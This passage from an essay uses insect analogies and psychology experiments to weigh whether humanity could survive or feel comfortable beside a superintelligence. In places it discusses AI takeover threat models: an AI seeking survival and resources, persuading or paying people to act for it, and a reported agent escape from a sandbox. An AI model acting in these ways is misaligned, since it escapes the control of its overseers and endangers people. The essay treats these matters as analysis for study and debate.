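Being able to run a program also probably doesn't amount to understanding it. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a Go program's calculation and still have no idea why its move was good. Deutsch could answer that understanding is a kind of program that a brain could run. But that program might need more memory than a brain has, and if most of it were on paper, it isn't clear that the person with the pencil would be the one who understood.

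Conitzer considers whether AI might end up only somewhat more intelligent than people, so that a talented person could almost reach its level on any one topic after a lifetime of study. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this. Human beings appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence, and he notes that after a century physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. Deutsch, who works on quantum mechanics, blames bad philosophy for that. If mathematicians come to understand Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis over the next few years, that would slightly support Deutsch's view, though one proof is only a small part of what a superintelligence might think.

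Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to measuring such a gap at all. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence is not a single scale with insects near the bottom and people near the top, because minds are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which hardly any person could do, so calling a machine "smarter than humans" is close to meaningless unless one says at what.

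*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage, Filan and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments of this kind by claiming that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because nobody can say whether "larger" refers to height, weight or volume. A lorry is larger than a person by all three measures, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise requires superiority in practically every field. The lack of a single scale also doesn't protect anyone in practice, since people poison ants even though ants can follow chemical trails that no person can smell.

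Kelly is right that a machine could be far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, and that this might leave people with some leverage. How much would depend on which skills the machine had. Conitzer thinks an AI system could be worse than people at developing new scientific theories, or unable to keep itself running for more than a year, and still wipe people out by rapidly deploying some organism. Carlsen isn't as far behind a chess program as an insect is behind a person. He knows the rules and can follow much of the program's play afterwards, but he would lose nearly every game. The premise that the gap would be as wide as the one between insects and people is therefore unproven, and people would have reason to worry about being outsmarted even if it were narrower.

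### The screwworm fly

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. People have driven it out of most of a continent by exploiting its mating habits. According to AP's *Rare Flesh-Eating Parasite Confirmed in Texas For First Time Since 1966*, females mate only once in their lives. The American entomologist Edward Knipling realised that a female who mated with a sterile male would therefore have no offspring. His colleagues bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes.

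Releasing sterile males works so well because they become more effective as the wild flies get rarer. Suppose a region has a million wild females and a million wild males, each generation normally just replaces itself, and people release two million sterile males in every generation. Only one male in three is then fertile, so the next generation has about 333,000 females. In that generation only one male in seven is fertile, so the one after it has about 48,000 females. The following one has about 1,100, and the one after that probably has none. An insecticide that killed two thirds of the flies in every generation would still leave more than 12,000 females after four generations.

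Releases of sterile males also become less effective as wild flies become more common. If an undisturbed population would multiply by *r* in each generation, then *N* wild males and *S* sterile ones leave *r* × *N*²/(*N* + *S*) wild males in the next. The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*r* − 1) × *N*. Shrinking a population that would otherwise grow fivefold therefore takes more than four sterile males for every wild one. With fewer than four, the wild population grows, and releasing the same number of sterile males achieves less the next time.

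The United States eradicated the fly in 1966, and the campaign eventually cleared Mexico and Central America and established a permanent barrier of sterile flies in Panama. In 2023 an outbreak surged in Panama, and the fly spread north. AP reports that by 2 June 2026 it had sickened more than 171,700 animals and 2,000 people in Central America and Mexico, and that ten people had died. It reached Texas that month. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November, 104 of them in November.

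The authorities are now short of sterile flies. The Texas Tribune's *To fight screwworm, the U.S. is opening a South Texas facility* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the world's only factory for them, in Panama, produced about 117 million a week. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) puts current production at about 200 million a week from two factories, which is not enough to cover the growing infested area. When officials moved some of the releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas. There had been only four new infestations in August and three in September, but an entomologist told the station that the summer heat was too much for screwworm flies, so the releases may have had little to do with the lull.

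The fly returned without outwitting people, who were no less intelligent in 2023 than in 1966. KEDT reports that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased movement of animals, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance, among other things. KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026) quotes the American agriculture secretary as saying that the flies travel long distances because people move animals. People's greater intelligence gave them a method to use against the fly, but using it also took decades of money, attention and agreement between governments.

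This suggests that people might survive a hostile superintelligence if it had other priorities or quarrelled with its own kind. But the fly had advantages that people lack. It survived in South America, which the campaign never reached, and a female lays hundreds of eggs, so a few survivors can rebuild a population within months. People are also still improving their method. American officials are testing an engineered strain that produces only males, according to Infobae's *Una plaga que Estados Unidos erradicó hace 60 años vuelve a instalarse* (2026), and this could double the effect of each batch.

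### What saved the cockroach

Some German cockroaches did defeat a human trick. In the 1980s manufacturers began to sell baits that combined an insecticide with glucose, a sugar that cockroaches like, but after several years some populations stopped eating them. Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal found the reason by recording signals from the taste hairs around the insects' mouths (*Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior in Cockroaches*, 2013). In ordinary cockroaches glucose excited the neurons that respond to sweet things, but in those that refused the bait it also excited the neurons that respond to bitter things. The trait is heritable, and *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that baits have induced this kind of resistance in several populations.

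Cockroaches evolved to avoid poisoned bait without any of them having to work out that it was poisoned. Suppose that one cockroach in 10,000 finds the glucose in the bait bitter and passes this on to its offspring, and that the bait kills nine in ten of the others in each generation. The ratio of cockroaches that refuse the bait to those that eat it then rises tenfold every generation, and after four generations the refusers make up about half the population. Four generations of German cockroaches take little more than a year.

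Glucose aversion is a handicap when food isn't poisoned. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, started 48 caged populations with both glucose-averse and ordinary cockroaches and gave them food without poison. After twelve months, ordinary cockroaches made up a larger share of the population than at the start on every diet. The aversion also interferes with courtship, because males attract females with sugary secretions. According to the review *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, these secretions put off glucose-averse females, and males have since evolved a different blend of sugars.

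People lack almost all the advantages that saved the cockroach. Adapting over four generations would take people about a century, and the superintelligence would have to keep using the same method all that time. In the example, nine in ten ordinary cockroaches die in the first generation. A person could take little comfort in the species surviving this way, because nearly all the individuals would die.

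People have culture instead, which works much faster. One person who recognises a fraud can warn millions the same day, whereas a cockroach can pass on its aversion only by breeding. Some groups, such as the Amish, also refuse new technology for their own reasons, and such a group might escape a danger it had never identified, as a few cockroaches did. But warnings only help if somebody notices the trick, and a superintelligence could also change its tricks. Once bait manufacturers knew what was wrong, they replaced the glucose with other sugars in far less time than the cockroaches had taken to evolve the aversion.

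### Hawking's cat and the Australian emus

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence alone gives little power. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), he asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. However well Hawking predicted the cat's behaviour, the cat would still stay out. An able-bodied genius such as Einstein could use force, but then he would be relying on strength rather than intelligence, and the cat might still put up considerable resistance.

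Cegłowski's example of Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier does show that a mind needs some way to act on the world, but Hawking could have asked an assistant to do it. People regularly get unwilling cats to the vet with carriers, food, sedatives and each other's help. A superintelligence sealed inside a computer would lack hands, but if it could talk to people, it could try to persuade or pay them to act for it. Developers are also giving AI agents more and more ways to act, and one agent has already escaped from OpenAI's sandbox.

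He also described Australia's "war" on emus, in which an organised group of people failed. In late 1932, soldiers with two machine guns set out to cull some 20,000 emus that were damaging wheat in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups that were hard to hit. The commander claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, and the army withdrew.

The farmers' campaign continued after the point where the story usually ends. The government paid bounties to hunters instead, who claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Long fences also kept many emus away from the wheat. The emus did well against a few soldiers with one bad plan, but worse once people had tried something else. That is roughly what one should expect when a much more intelligent party has time to learn from its mistakes. The failure of the army's first plan still matters, though, because if a superintelligence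 gave itself away by a failed first attempt, people might still be able to shut it down.

A large gap in intelligence gives power only to a being that also has the means to act, a reason to persist and enough time. Unlike a fly or cockroach facing a human, people can influence some of these conditions now, for instance by limiting what AI systems can access.

### Whether power brings indifference

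People have great power over insects and treat them in very different ways. They have set out to exterminate the screwworm and, in some regions, the mosquitoes that carry malaria. They farm other insects, and Abraham Rowe estimated in *Insects Raised for Food and Feed* (2020) that farms raise between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion a year. Beekeepers look after about 100 million hives, treating the bees for mites and feeding them in lean months, mostly because they want honey and pollination.

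People also protect some insects that are of no practical use to them. Conservationists valued the large blue butterfly for its beauty and rarity, but they had to understand its needs before they could help it. The biologist Jeremy Thomas found that its caterpillars depend on a single species of red ant, which needs short, warm turf. Some people had earlier tried to protect the butterfly by fencing out collectors, but the fences also kept out grazing animals, and the grass grew too long for the ants. The large blue died out in Britain in 1979, after Thomas's discovery. Conservationists later brought in butterflies from Sweden and kept the turf short, and the large blue now breeds at dozens of sites.

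People mostly ignore insects. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues estimated in *The Abundance, Biomass, and Distribution of Ants on Earth* (2022) that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Almost all of them live and die without anyone taking an interest. Scientists have named about a million species of insect and have assessed the extinction risk of only about 1% of them.

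Insects that people ignore can still be harmed by what people do. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of trillions over the American plains in the 1870s, but nobody has collected a live one since 1902. In *Locust* (2004), the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argued that settlers wiped it out by ploughing and irrigating the mountain valleys where it laid its eggs. Farmers would have gladly exterminated the locust, but they didn't know they were doing it. This is very close to what Hawking described.

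The cause of a more recent decline is still uncertain. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues reported in *More Than 75 Percent Decline Over 27 Years in Total Flying Insect Biomass in Protected Areas* (2017) that the mass of flying insects caught in 63 German nature reserves had fallen by 76%. Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020) combined 166 long-term surveys from around the world and found that insects on land had declined by about 9% per decade, but that freshwater insects had increased by about 11%, which they suggested may be due to cleaner water. People usually clean up rivers for the sake of their own health or of fish, so insects can also benefit from projects that weren't meant to help them.

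People may be hostile to insects, use them, feel affection for them or neglect them, depending on what they want. Even the same householder may poison ants in the kitchen and plant flowers for butterflies. The premise that power brings indifference is therefore false as a general rule. More accurately, power makes the weaker party's fate depend on the stronger party's aims.

If a superintelligence were indifferent to people, they might not do as well as ants do now. Ants can live in small spaces that people don't use, but people need farmland, water and power, and a machine might want the land and the power too. Hawking pointed out on Reddit that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its ultimate goal was, because both would help it achieve that goal. Building a reservoir in one valley floods a few anthills, but a superintelligence that wanted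 most of the sunlight falling on the earth would leave little room for anyone else.

Unlike gorillas and insects, people are building the being that would be superior to them, so they could in principle make it care about them. Bostrom mentions this advantage right after his gorilla comparison.

### Why people don't trade with ants

One hope is that a superintelligence would leave people in peace because it could gain more from trade than from conflict. The standard reply is that people don't trade with ants, which suggests that ants have nothing worth buying or that people could take it by force. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, the AI researcher Grace (2023) argued that people don't do so because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects or delivering glue to a crack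 deep in a wall, and people can't force them to do it.

She backed this up with a rough estimate. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or around $3 worth of sugar. She raised their wages to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while people charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning. Even a much simpler bargain would be worthwhile, such as giving the ants honey in the garden if they left the house, because the householder would no longer need poisoned bait.

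Grace concluded that the communication barrier to trade with ants would not apply to AI systems, because they can already talk to people. She argued that even if a superintelligence's concepts were beyond people, a simple bargain wouldn't require many shared concepts. But she thought the comparison was worse for people in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can.

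Critics doubt that communication is the main obstacle, because an ant that understood English would still need to plan the cleaning, recognise when the floor was clean and remember the deal. People can do all of these things, so this objection matters less for them. A more troubling objection is that communication has often failed to produce fair trade between human beings. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, but still forced them to work because they had the power to do it.

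Trade with a superintelligence may also pay people too little to live on. The principle of comparative advantage implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can concentrate on what it does best and leave other tasks to its partner. But the principle doesn't guarantee the weaker partner a living wage. If a machine could do a day of someone's work with ten cents' worth of electricity, a self-interested superintelligence would pay her no more than ten cents. If it could also use her land for something more valuable, it might prefer having the land to trading with her.

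Grace's simplest bargain, in which the ants leave the house and people don't kill them, has a similar weakness. The ants are better off than if they were poisoned, but they get only what people choose to offer and could do nothing if people broke the agreement. Grace has shown that people would not be useless to a superintelligence merely because it was far more intelligent, but not that they could rely on being useful or would get good terms while they were.

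### Human beings who serve ants

Conitzer argues that even if a superintelligence wanted to do what people asked, there might be no good way for people to ask. He can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have managed to align humans, meaning that these humans do what the ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. He presents the results as seven short memoirs by the humans.

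In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They are devoted to these tasks but never study the world beyond them, so they are helpless when a disease kills the colonies. The next humans are freer and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them right beside the ants' nests to have more to kill. The ants would be better off without these humans, and nobody could explain the farms to them.

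Several of the memoirs describe attempts to keep the humans' knowledge while preventing such surprises. One group is allowed to study anything in its spare time but can help the ants only in the old ways. It identifies the fungus that is killing the colonies but keeps building bridges, though the ants need fewer and fewer of them. Another group is allowed to inform the ants but not to act for them. It learns to tell them where food and predators are but can't explain infection, and the ants die of the fungus. Conitzer compares this with proposals for an AI that only answers questions. A third group is allowed to act on its theories, but only in ways that ants could recognise. It leads infected ants away from the nest but isn't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

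In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories, start to deflect meteorites and plan to move the earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants are extremely well protected, but they must stay on earth in traditional hills, even if they might have liked to settle other planets in slightly different ones. Conitzer also has misgivings about using the whole universe to serve one species on one planet.

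In the last memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, over some opposition, that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to see how other colonies turn out. The question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be very different from the ants whose wishes the council is supposed to serve. The council could instead try to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

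Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory, for much the same reason in each case. If the humans do only what ants can understand, they can't use most of their knowledge to help, but if they do more, the ants no longer direct what happens. He acknowledges that he may have missed a better arrangement, and that some people might settle for one of these, presumably the one with the laboratories on Mars. He also thinks people could feel more at ease about leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong, since a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them. But he adds that these facts might favour replacing humanity with a society of lizards.

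The memoirs depend on ants being unable to understand what is going on, so they apply to people only if the gap is that large. The group that could only inform the ants failed because ants can't grasp what an infection is. People can understand infections, and they can also follow good advice without understanding all of it, as the heart patient does when he takes his pills. If Deutsch is even roughly right, an AI that only answered questions could help people a great deal.

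### What the comparison means for comfort

Insects are no guide to how people would feel, because insects presumably never think about their position. People who knew that a superintelligence was managing them might be miserable even on an Earth as well protected as the one in the Mars memoir, or they might be as content as Butler's opponent of machines feared.

The comparison is more useful for judging whether comfort would be justified. It undermines one common reason for calm, that people could look after themselves in a conflict because they are clever and numerous. Screwworm flies were numerous too, and a much smaller gap in intelligence than the one between flies and people can be enough to lose a contest. The comparison gives no good reason to expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, since people, the only known example of a species with such power, are not consistently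 indifferent to insects. People's feelings about insects also come from human needs, tastes and fears, and a machine might share none of these.

The answer also depends on whether the concern is for humanity or for oneself. Ants as a group are doing very well in a world dominated by humans, but this doesn't help a colony in a valley about to be flooded for a reservoir. Similarly, a person might be fairly sure that humanity would survive alongside a superintelligence and still have no good reason to feel safe herself.

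## Experiments on how people react to machines that outperform them

Psychologists can ask people how they feel about a machine that is better than they are at something. In a typical experiment, they randomly divide a few hundred volunteers into groups, show each group a different video or text about a robot or AI system, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, the researchers can work out what caused a difference in feeling, which they couldn't do with a single case such as Lee Sedol's retirement from Go.

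None of the participants in these experiments met a superintelligence. Most spent a few minutes with a machine that had one or two superior abilities and no power over them. Their answers are evidence of how people first react to being surpassed, but they can't show whether people would be right to feel comfortable.

### Threats to safety and threats to identity

Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish two kinds of threat that people perceive from outsiders. A *realistic threat* endangers safety, jobs or resources, and an *identity threat* endangers what makes one's group distinct or valuable. Residents of a small town might fear that newcomers will take their jobs, or that the local dialect will die out. Being outranked by a machine would mainly be an identity threat. Losing control to one would be a realistic threat, though it could also be an identity threat for people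 who are proud that humanity runs its own affairs.

For *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans one of four versions of a four-minute film in the style of a documentary about robotics. Some participants saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that was made to look like the engineer who built it. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. In half of the versions, the robot and the narrator claimed that new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they claimed only that robots could do these things.

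Participants who heard the android claim superiority rated the identity threat from robots at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 3.65 for those who heard the same claim from NAO. Without the claim, the ratings were 3.87 for the android and 3.74 for NAO, which was not a reliable difference. Ratings of realistic threat followed the same pattern, and hearing the android claim superiority also reduced support for spending taxes on robotics research.

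The researchers had expected the claim of superiority to worry people by itself, but it made no reliable difference when it came from NAO. Viewers probably didn't simply disbelieve NAO, because 85 people in a pilot study had thought the two robots about equally capable. The effects were small, however, and the android may have differed from NAO in other ways, such as by being more repulsive. If human likeness is what matters, people might feel less threatened by a superintelligence in a data centre than by one with a face. But a chatbot can seem human by the way it talks, and the experiment varied only how the robots looked.

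### Near rivals and remote superiors

In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people judge their abilities by comparing themselves with others when they have no objective measure. He thought people are less likely to compare themselves with someone as the difference in ability grows. One of his examples was a beginner at chess, who doesn't compare himself with the recognised masters.

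Abraham Tesser later argued that the pain of being outdone depends on how close the other person is and how much one cares about the skill. A violinist's success may please her brother if he has no musical ambitions but hurt him if he plays the violin too. In 1980 Tesser and Jonathan Smith had men give clues to friends and strangers in a word game. When the men believed that the game measured important skills, they gave harder clues to their friends than to strangers.

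Together these theories predict that people will be most uncomfortable with a machine that is slightly better than they are at their own work, and calmer once it is far ahead. This would help explain why Kasparov suffered over a match he thought he could have won, while hardly anyone minds losing to a chess program on a phone.

For *Monetary-Incentive Competition Between Humans and Robots* (2019), Kshirsagar and colleagues at Cornell University had sixty people compete against a robot arm. The task was to count how often the letter G appeared in a string of characters and put a block in the matching bin. The researchers varied the robot's performance and the size of a cash prize over ten rounds. The difference between the two scores determined the participant's chance of winning the prize in a lottery.

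When the robot did better, participants liked it less, rated themselves as less competent and tried slightly less hard. Trying less could have been sensible, since a person who is probably going to lose gains little from effort, but that doesn't explain why they felt less competent. Few people take pride in counting Gs, so Tesser's theory would predict little distress. The fall in self-rating suggests that people can compare themselves with a machine even at a task they don't care about. But the study was small and measured feelings within a single session.

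Being replaced by a person may hurt more than being replaced by a machine. In *Psychological Reactions to Human Versus Robotic Job Replacement* (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni reported eleven studies with more than 2,000 people. Most participants thought it better for other workers to lose their jobs to people than to robots, but when they imagined losing their own jobs, most preferred to lose them to a robot. The researchers think this is because people compare themselves less with machines, so being replaced by one does less damage to their self-worth. However, the same participants thought robots were the greater danger to their economic future.

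Most of these participants only imagined being replaced, although the researchers found a similar pattern among people who had recently lost their jobs. The participants also answered before machines could write essays or hold a conversation. Losing a job to an AI system that can argue and joke might feel more like losing it to a person. The mathematicians' grief in October 2026 suggests that people can be hurt by losing to a machine.

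Remote superiors can do harm too. Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about an outstanding student in her final year (*Superstars and Me*, 1997). First-year students tended to feel inspired because they still had time to match her. Final-year students, who no longer had time, tended not to feel inspired, and many dismissed the comparison as irrelevant. This defense works only if people can stop comparing, which might be difficult for someone who works every day beside a machine that outperforms them.

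People who feel threatened by a machine may still be willing to interact with it. Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, reports two experiments in which people worked with a machine that outperformed them at job-related tasks. In a laboratory, 104 people worked with a NAO robot, and 589 others worked online with a simulated AI system. As Grundke had predicted, participants felt their status was threatened. But the more threatened they felt, the more willing they were to interact with the machine, which was the opposite of what she had expected.

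Grundke's data suggest a reason for this. The machine's perceived usefulness best predicted whether people were willing to interact with it, and also explained why they felt threatened. A colleague who solves every problem in the office is helpful, but can also threaten one's standing. Her participants were willing to interact with the machine despite feeling threatened, so heavy use of AI is weak evidence that people are comfortable with it. However, the link between threat and willingness is only a correlation, and it is easier to say one would work with a machine than to do so for years.

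### Taking pride in what machines lack

Turing complained that people who spoke about thinking machines usually offered some comfort by naming something no machine could do. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, noticed a similar habit when people discussed AlphaGo's victories. Simmons reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) that Santoro thought people often seemed defensive and that the talk "would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do".

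Santoro and Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They first listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI could also do ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans above AI on all 20, but by a much larger margin on the distinctive ones.

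About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each human attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a later study, just mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect. People did not play down logic and language, although the researchers had expected them to. Simmons quotes Santoro as saying that participants did not call logic less central to human nature even if humans were no longer the best at it.

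People may stay comfortable by putting more weight on the abilities machines lack, but Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, not how participants felt. The ratings might also have changed because people who learn that machines can use language reasonably conclude that language does not set humans apart.

If this is a defence, it works only while machines lack some attributes. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have better social skills than anyone, so a sense of humour would probably not stay on the list. Feeling love and happiness might stay on it longer, because a machine could surpass people at every task without feeling anything. People who were sure that machines feel nothing could keep this consolation however intelligent the machines became.

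Participants also read these articles in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened, and whether they will eventually get used to new advances. Santoro and Monin didn't follow the same people over time, so their experiments can't show this.

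Belief in human uniqueness was only weakly related to how 296 students in Poland felt about working with AI. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) surveyed them for *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, which developed the AGAWA scale, a four-statement measure of attitudes to generative AI as a colleague. Belief in human uniqueness correlated with this attitude at −0.225, accounting for about 5% of the variation between students. Anxiety about interacting with AI correlated at −0.562, accounting for about 32%. The researchers also asked whether students expected AI to surpass human intellect in their lifetimes, but left this statement out of the scale because the answers didn't fit with the other four.

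Students could expect machines to surpass people and still want their help, or avoid them without expecting to be surpassed. A survey like this can't show whether anxiety keeps students away from AI or whether using AI makes them less anxious. Most of the students were also in the social sciences, and a mathematician might care more about being surpassed.

### The robot with X-ray vision

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a robot with extreme abilities, compared with one with ordinary abilities, could make people in general seem more human. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when the gap between human and machine abilities gets very large.

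Their explanation relies on two ways an example can affect a judgment. If the example seems typical enough to belong to the group being judged, people's opinion of the group moves towards it, which psychologists call assimilation. If the example is too extreme to belong, people use it as a standard and their judgment moves away from it, which is called contrast. Kim and McGill cite earlier research in which people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

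Kim and McGill reasoned that people group a machine that seems to have feelings with human beings. But people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, so assimilation should shift their view of human beings toward their view of the machine, making human beings seem less human.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then somewhat more willing to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, house employees in tiny capsule rooms and track their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 among those who saw parkour.

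In another experiment, 280 people rated both AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, a mindless object, to 100, a fully developed human being. Those who had read that AI was getting very good at understanding emotions rated AI at 41 and the stranger at 78. Those who had read that it was still bad at this rated AI at 27 and the stranger at 83.

The experiment on extreme abilities had 451 participants, who again watched Atlas either dance or do parkour. All read that Atlas could find its way around and make decisions in rescue operations. Half also read that its vision extended to infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. All participants then answered eight questions about people in general, such as whether people are cold like a robot or lack self-restraint like an animal. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means participants saw people as less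 human.

| What participants saw | Robot with ordinary abilities | Robot with superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Superhuman vision lowered the score by about half a point among people who had seen the robot dance, but made no reliable difference among those who had seen parkour. Feelings of threat didn't explain the pattern. In a pretest, 308 other people saw the robot as having about as much of a mind with superhuman vision as without it. Kim and McGill concluded that X-ray vision had made the boundary between people and machines clearer, so participants contrasted the two instead of grouping them together.

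If the same thing happened with a superintelligence, people might feel that their humanity was in question while machines were roughly their equals, and stop feeling this once machines were far more capable. A gap as large as the one between people and insects would then be easier to live with than a small one, which fits Festinger's observation that a beginner at chess does not compare himself with the masters.

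There are reasons to doubt that the result extends this far. Seeing X-rays is not a form of intelligence, and people have never based their self-respect on their eyesight. They don't feel diminished by dogs' far better sense of smell, either. In a study with 651 participants, Kim and McGill did test an intelligent machine, but it was an ordinary medical diagnosis program, not one far beyond human ability. People's view of humanity was almost the same after reading about it as after reading about a simple program that analysed surveys.

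The experiment also lacked a group that saw no robot, so it shows that people seemed more human after the dancing robot with superhuman vision than after the one without it, but not that they seemed more human than usual. The score of 2.83 is very close to the 2.86 in the group that read about the survey program, although those participants were in a different study.

Contrast moves a judgment of people away from the standard they are compared with, so the effect depends on whether that standard is above or below them. The robot seemed less human than people, so people seemed more human by contrast. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people, so it should make them seem less intelligent, just as thinking about Michael Jordan made them seem less athletic. Someone who lived with a superintelligence might therefore feel entirely human but unintelligent. If she also came to believe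 that it felt joy and grief more deeply than any person could, she might feel less human too.

Two other experiments on a superhuman ability, reported by Grundke with 335 and 536 participants, point the other way. People found robots that could read thoughts eerier than robots that could read emotions, which people can do themselves. Eeriness is a different measure from perceived humanness, so the two findings are compatible. But reading thoughts is much closer to outsmarting someone than seeing through walls is, because it helps the robot predict what a person will do. The robot could also use this ability against people, whereas a rescue robot uses X-ray vision to help them.

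Even if a wide gap in ability made people feel better about their rank, it would not make them safer. A machine so far ahead that people no longer compared themselves with it might also be one they could no longer control.

### Human likeness, feelings and independence

Newer experiments isolate some other possible causes of unease about machines. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions to robots that match people perfectly, by showing photographs of people and telling some participants that these were advanced humanoid robots. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected their comfort to be 7.01 with a human, 5.67 with the supposed robot and 4.30 with today's imperfect robots. In a second experiment, average comfort with shopping at a pharmacy was 9.11 when the woman in the picture was described as human and 5.35 when she was described as a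 robot.

People saw the same pictures in both cases, so their beliefs about the machine must have caused the discomfort. In another experiment, some participants rated an employee they thought was human, then learned that she was a robot and rated her again. Their new ratings were about as low as those of people who had known from the start. But among people who had known from the start, the 35% who had shown the least prejudice against robots in an earlier survey rated the robot about as highly as the human.

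De Freitas and colleagues also found that comfort and identity threat can rise together. They had 200 people watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. People who heard that robots could be conscious felt more comfortable about shopping in a store with robot staff (5.11 compared with 3.88), but also thought that robots did more to blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 compared with 4.08). Someone can evidently be at ease with a particular robot and still see robots as a challenge to what makes people special. However, comfort in a shop is a much smaller matter than comfort about humanity's place, and none of these robots was better than people at anything important.

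People seem to worry more about an AI that acts independently than about one that has feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on, and when a cool breeze entered the room it stopped its calculations to read about wind. The sentient version took intense pleasure in the breeze. Each description, tested alone, added about half a point out of 7 to people's sense that AI might harm them or others. Over all four experiments, autonomy increased this sense of threat more than sentience did.

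An earlier experiment by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (*Can We Control It?*, 2017) likewise found that people saw robots as a greater threat to safety, jobs and human identity if the robots could act on their own. This suggests that people are sensitive to loss of control even when nobody has told them the machine is more intelligent. But the autonomous Corion didn't increase support for banning advanced AI when Pauketat and colleagues tested it alone. In the story, Corion is an office assistant that has to work overtime because its boss blames it for a mistake, which may also make it hard to fear.

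### Whether machines bring people together

Fear of a common rival might make people friendlier to one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that robots make the differences between human groups look small. For example, Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but unlike robots, they are all made of flesh and blood. The researchers tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants.

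In one study of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions or sexual orientations, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). In another, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that automation was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named an average of 0.38 groups, out of four, that they would not want as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among those who read that automation was largely a myth.

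The difference was small, and because no group read about something else, nobody can tell whether the first article reduced prejudice or the second increased it. In later studies, Jackson and colleagues found that subtler reminders of robots made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and to pay them equally in an economic game. The reminders seemed to work by making participants identify with humanity as a whole.

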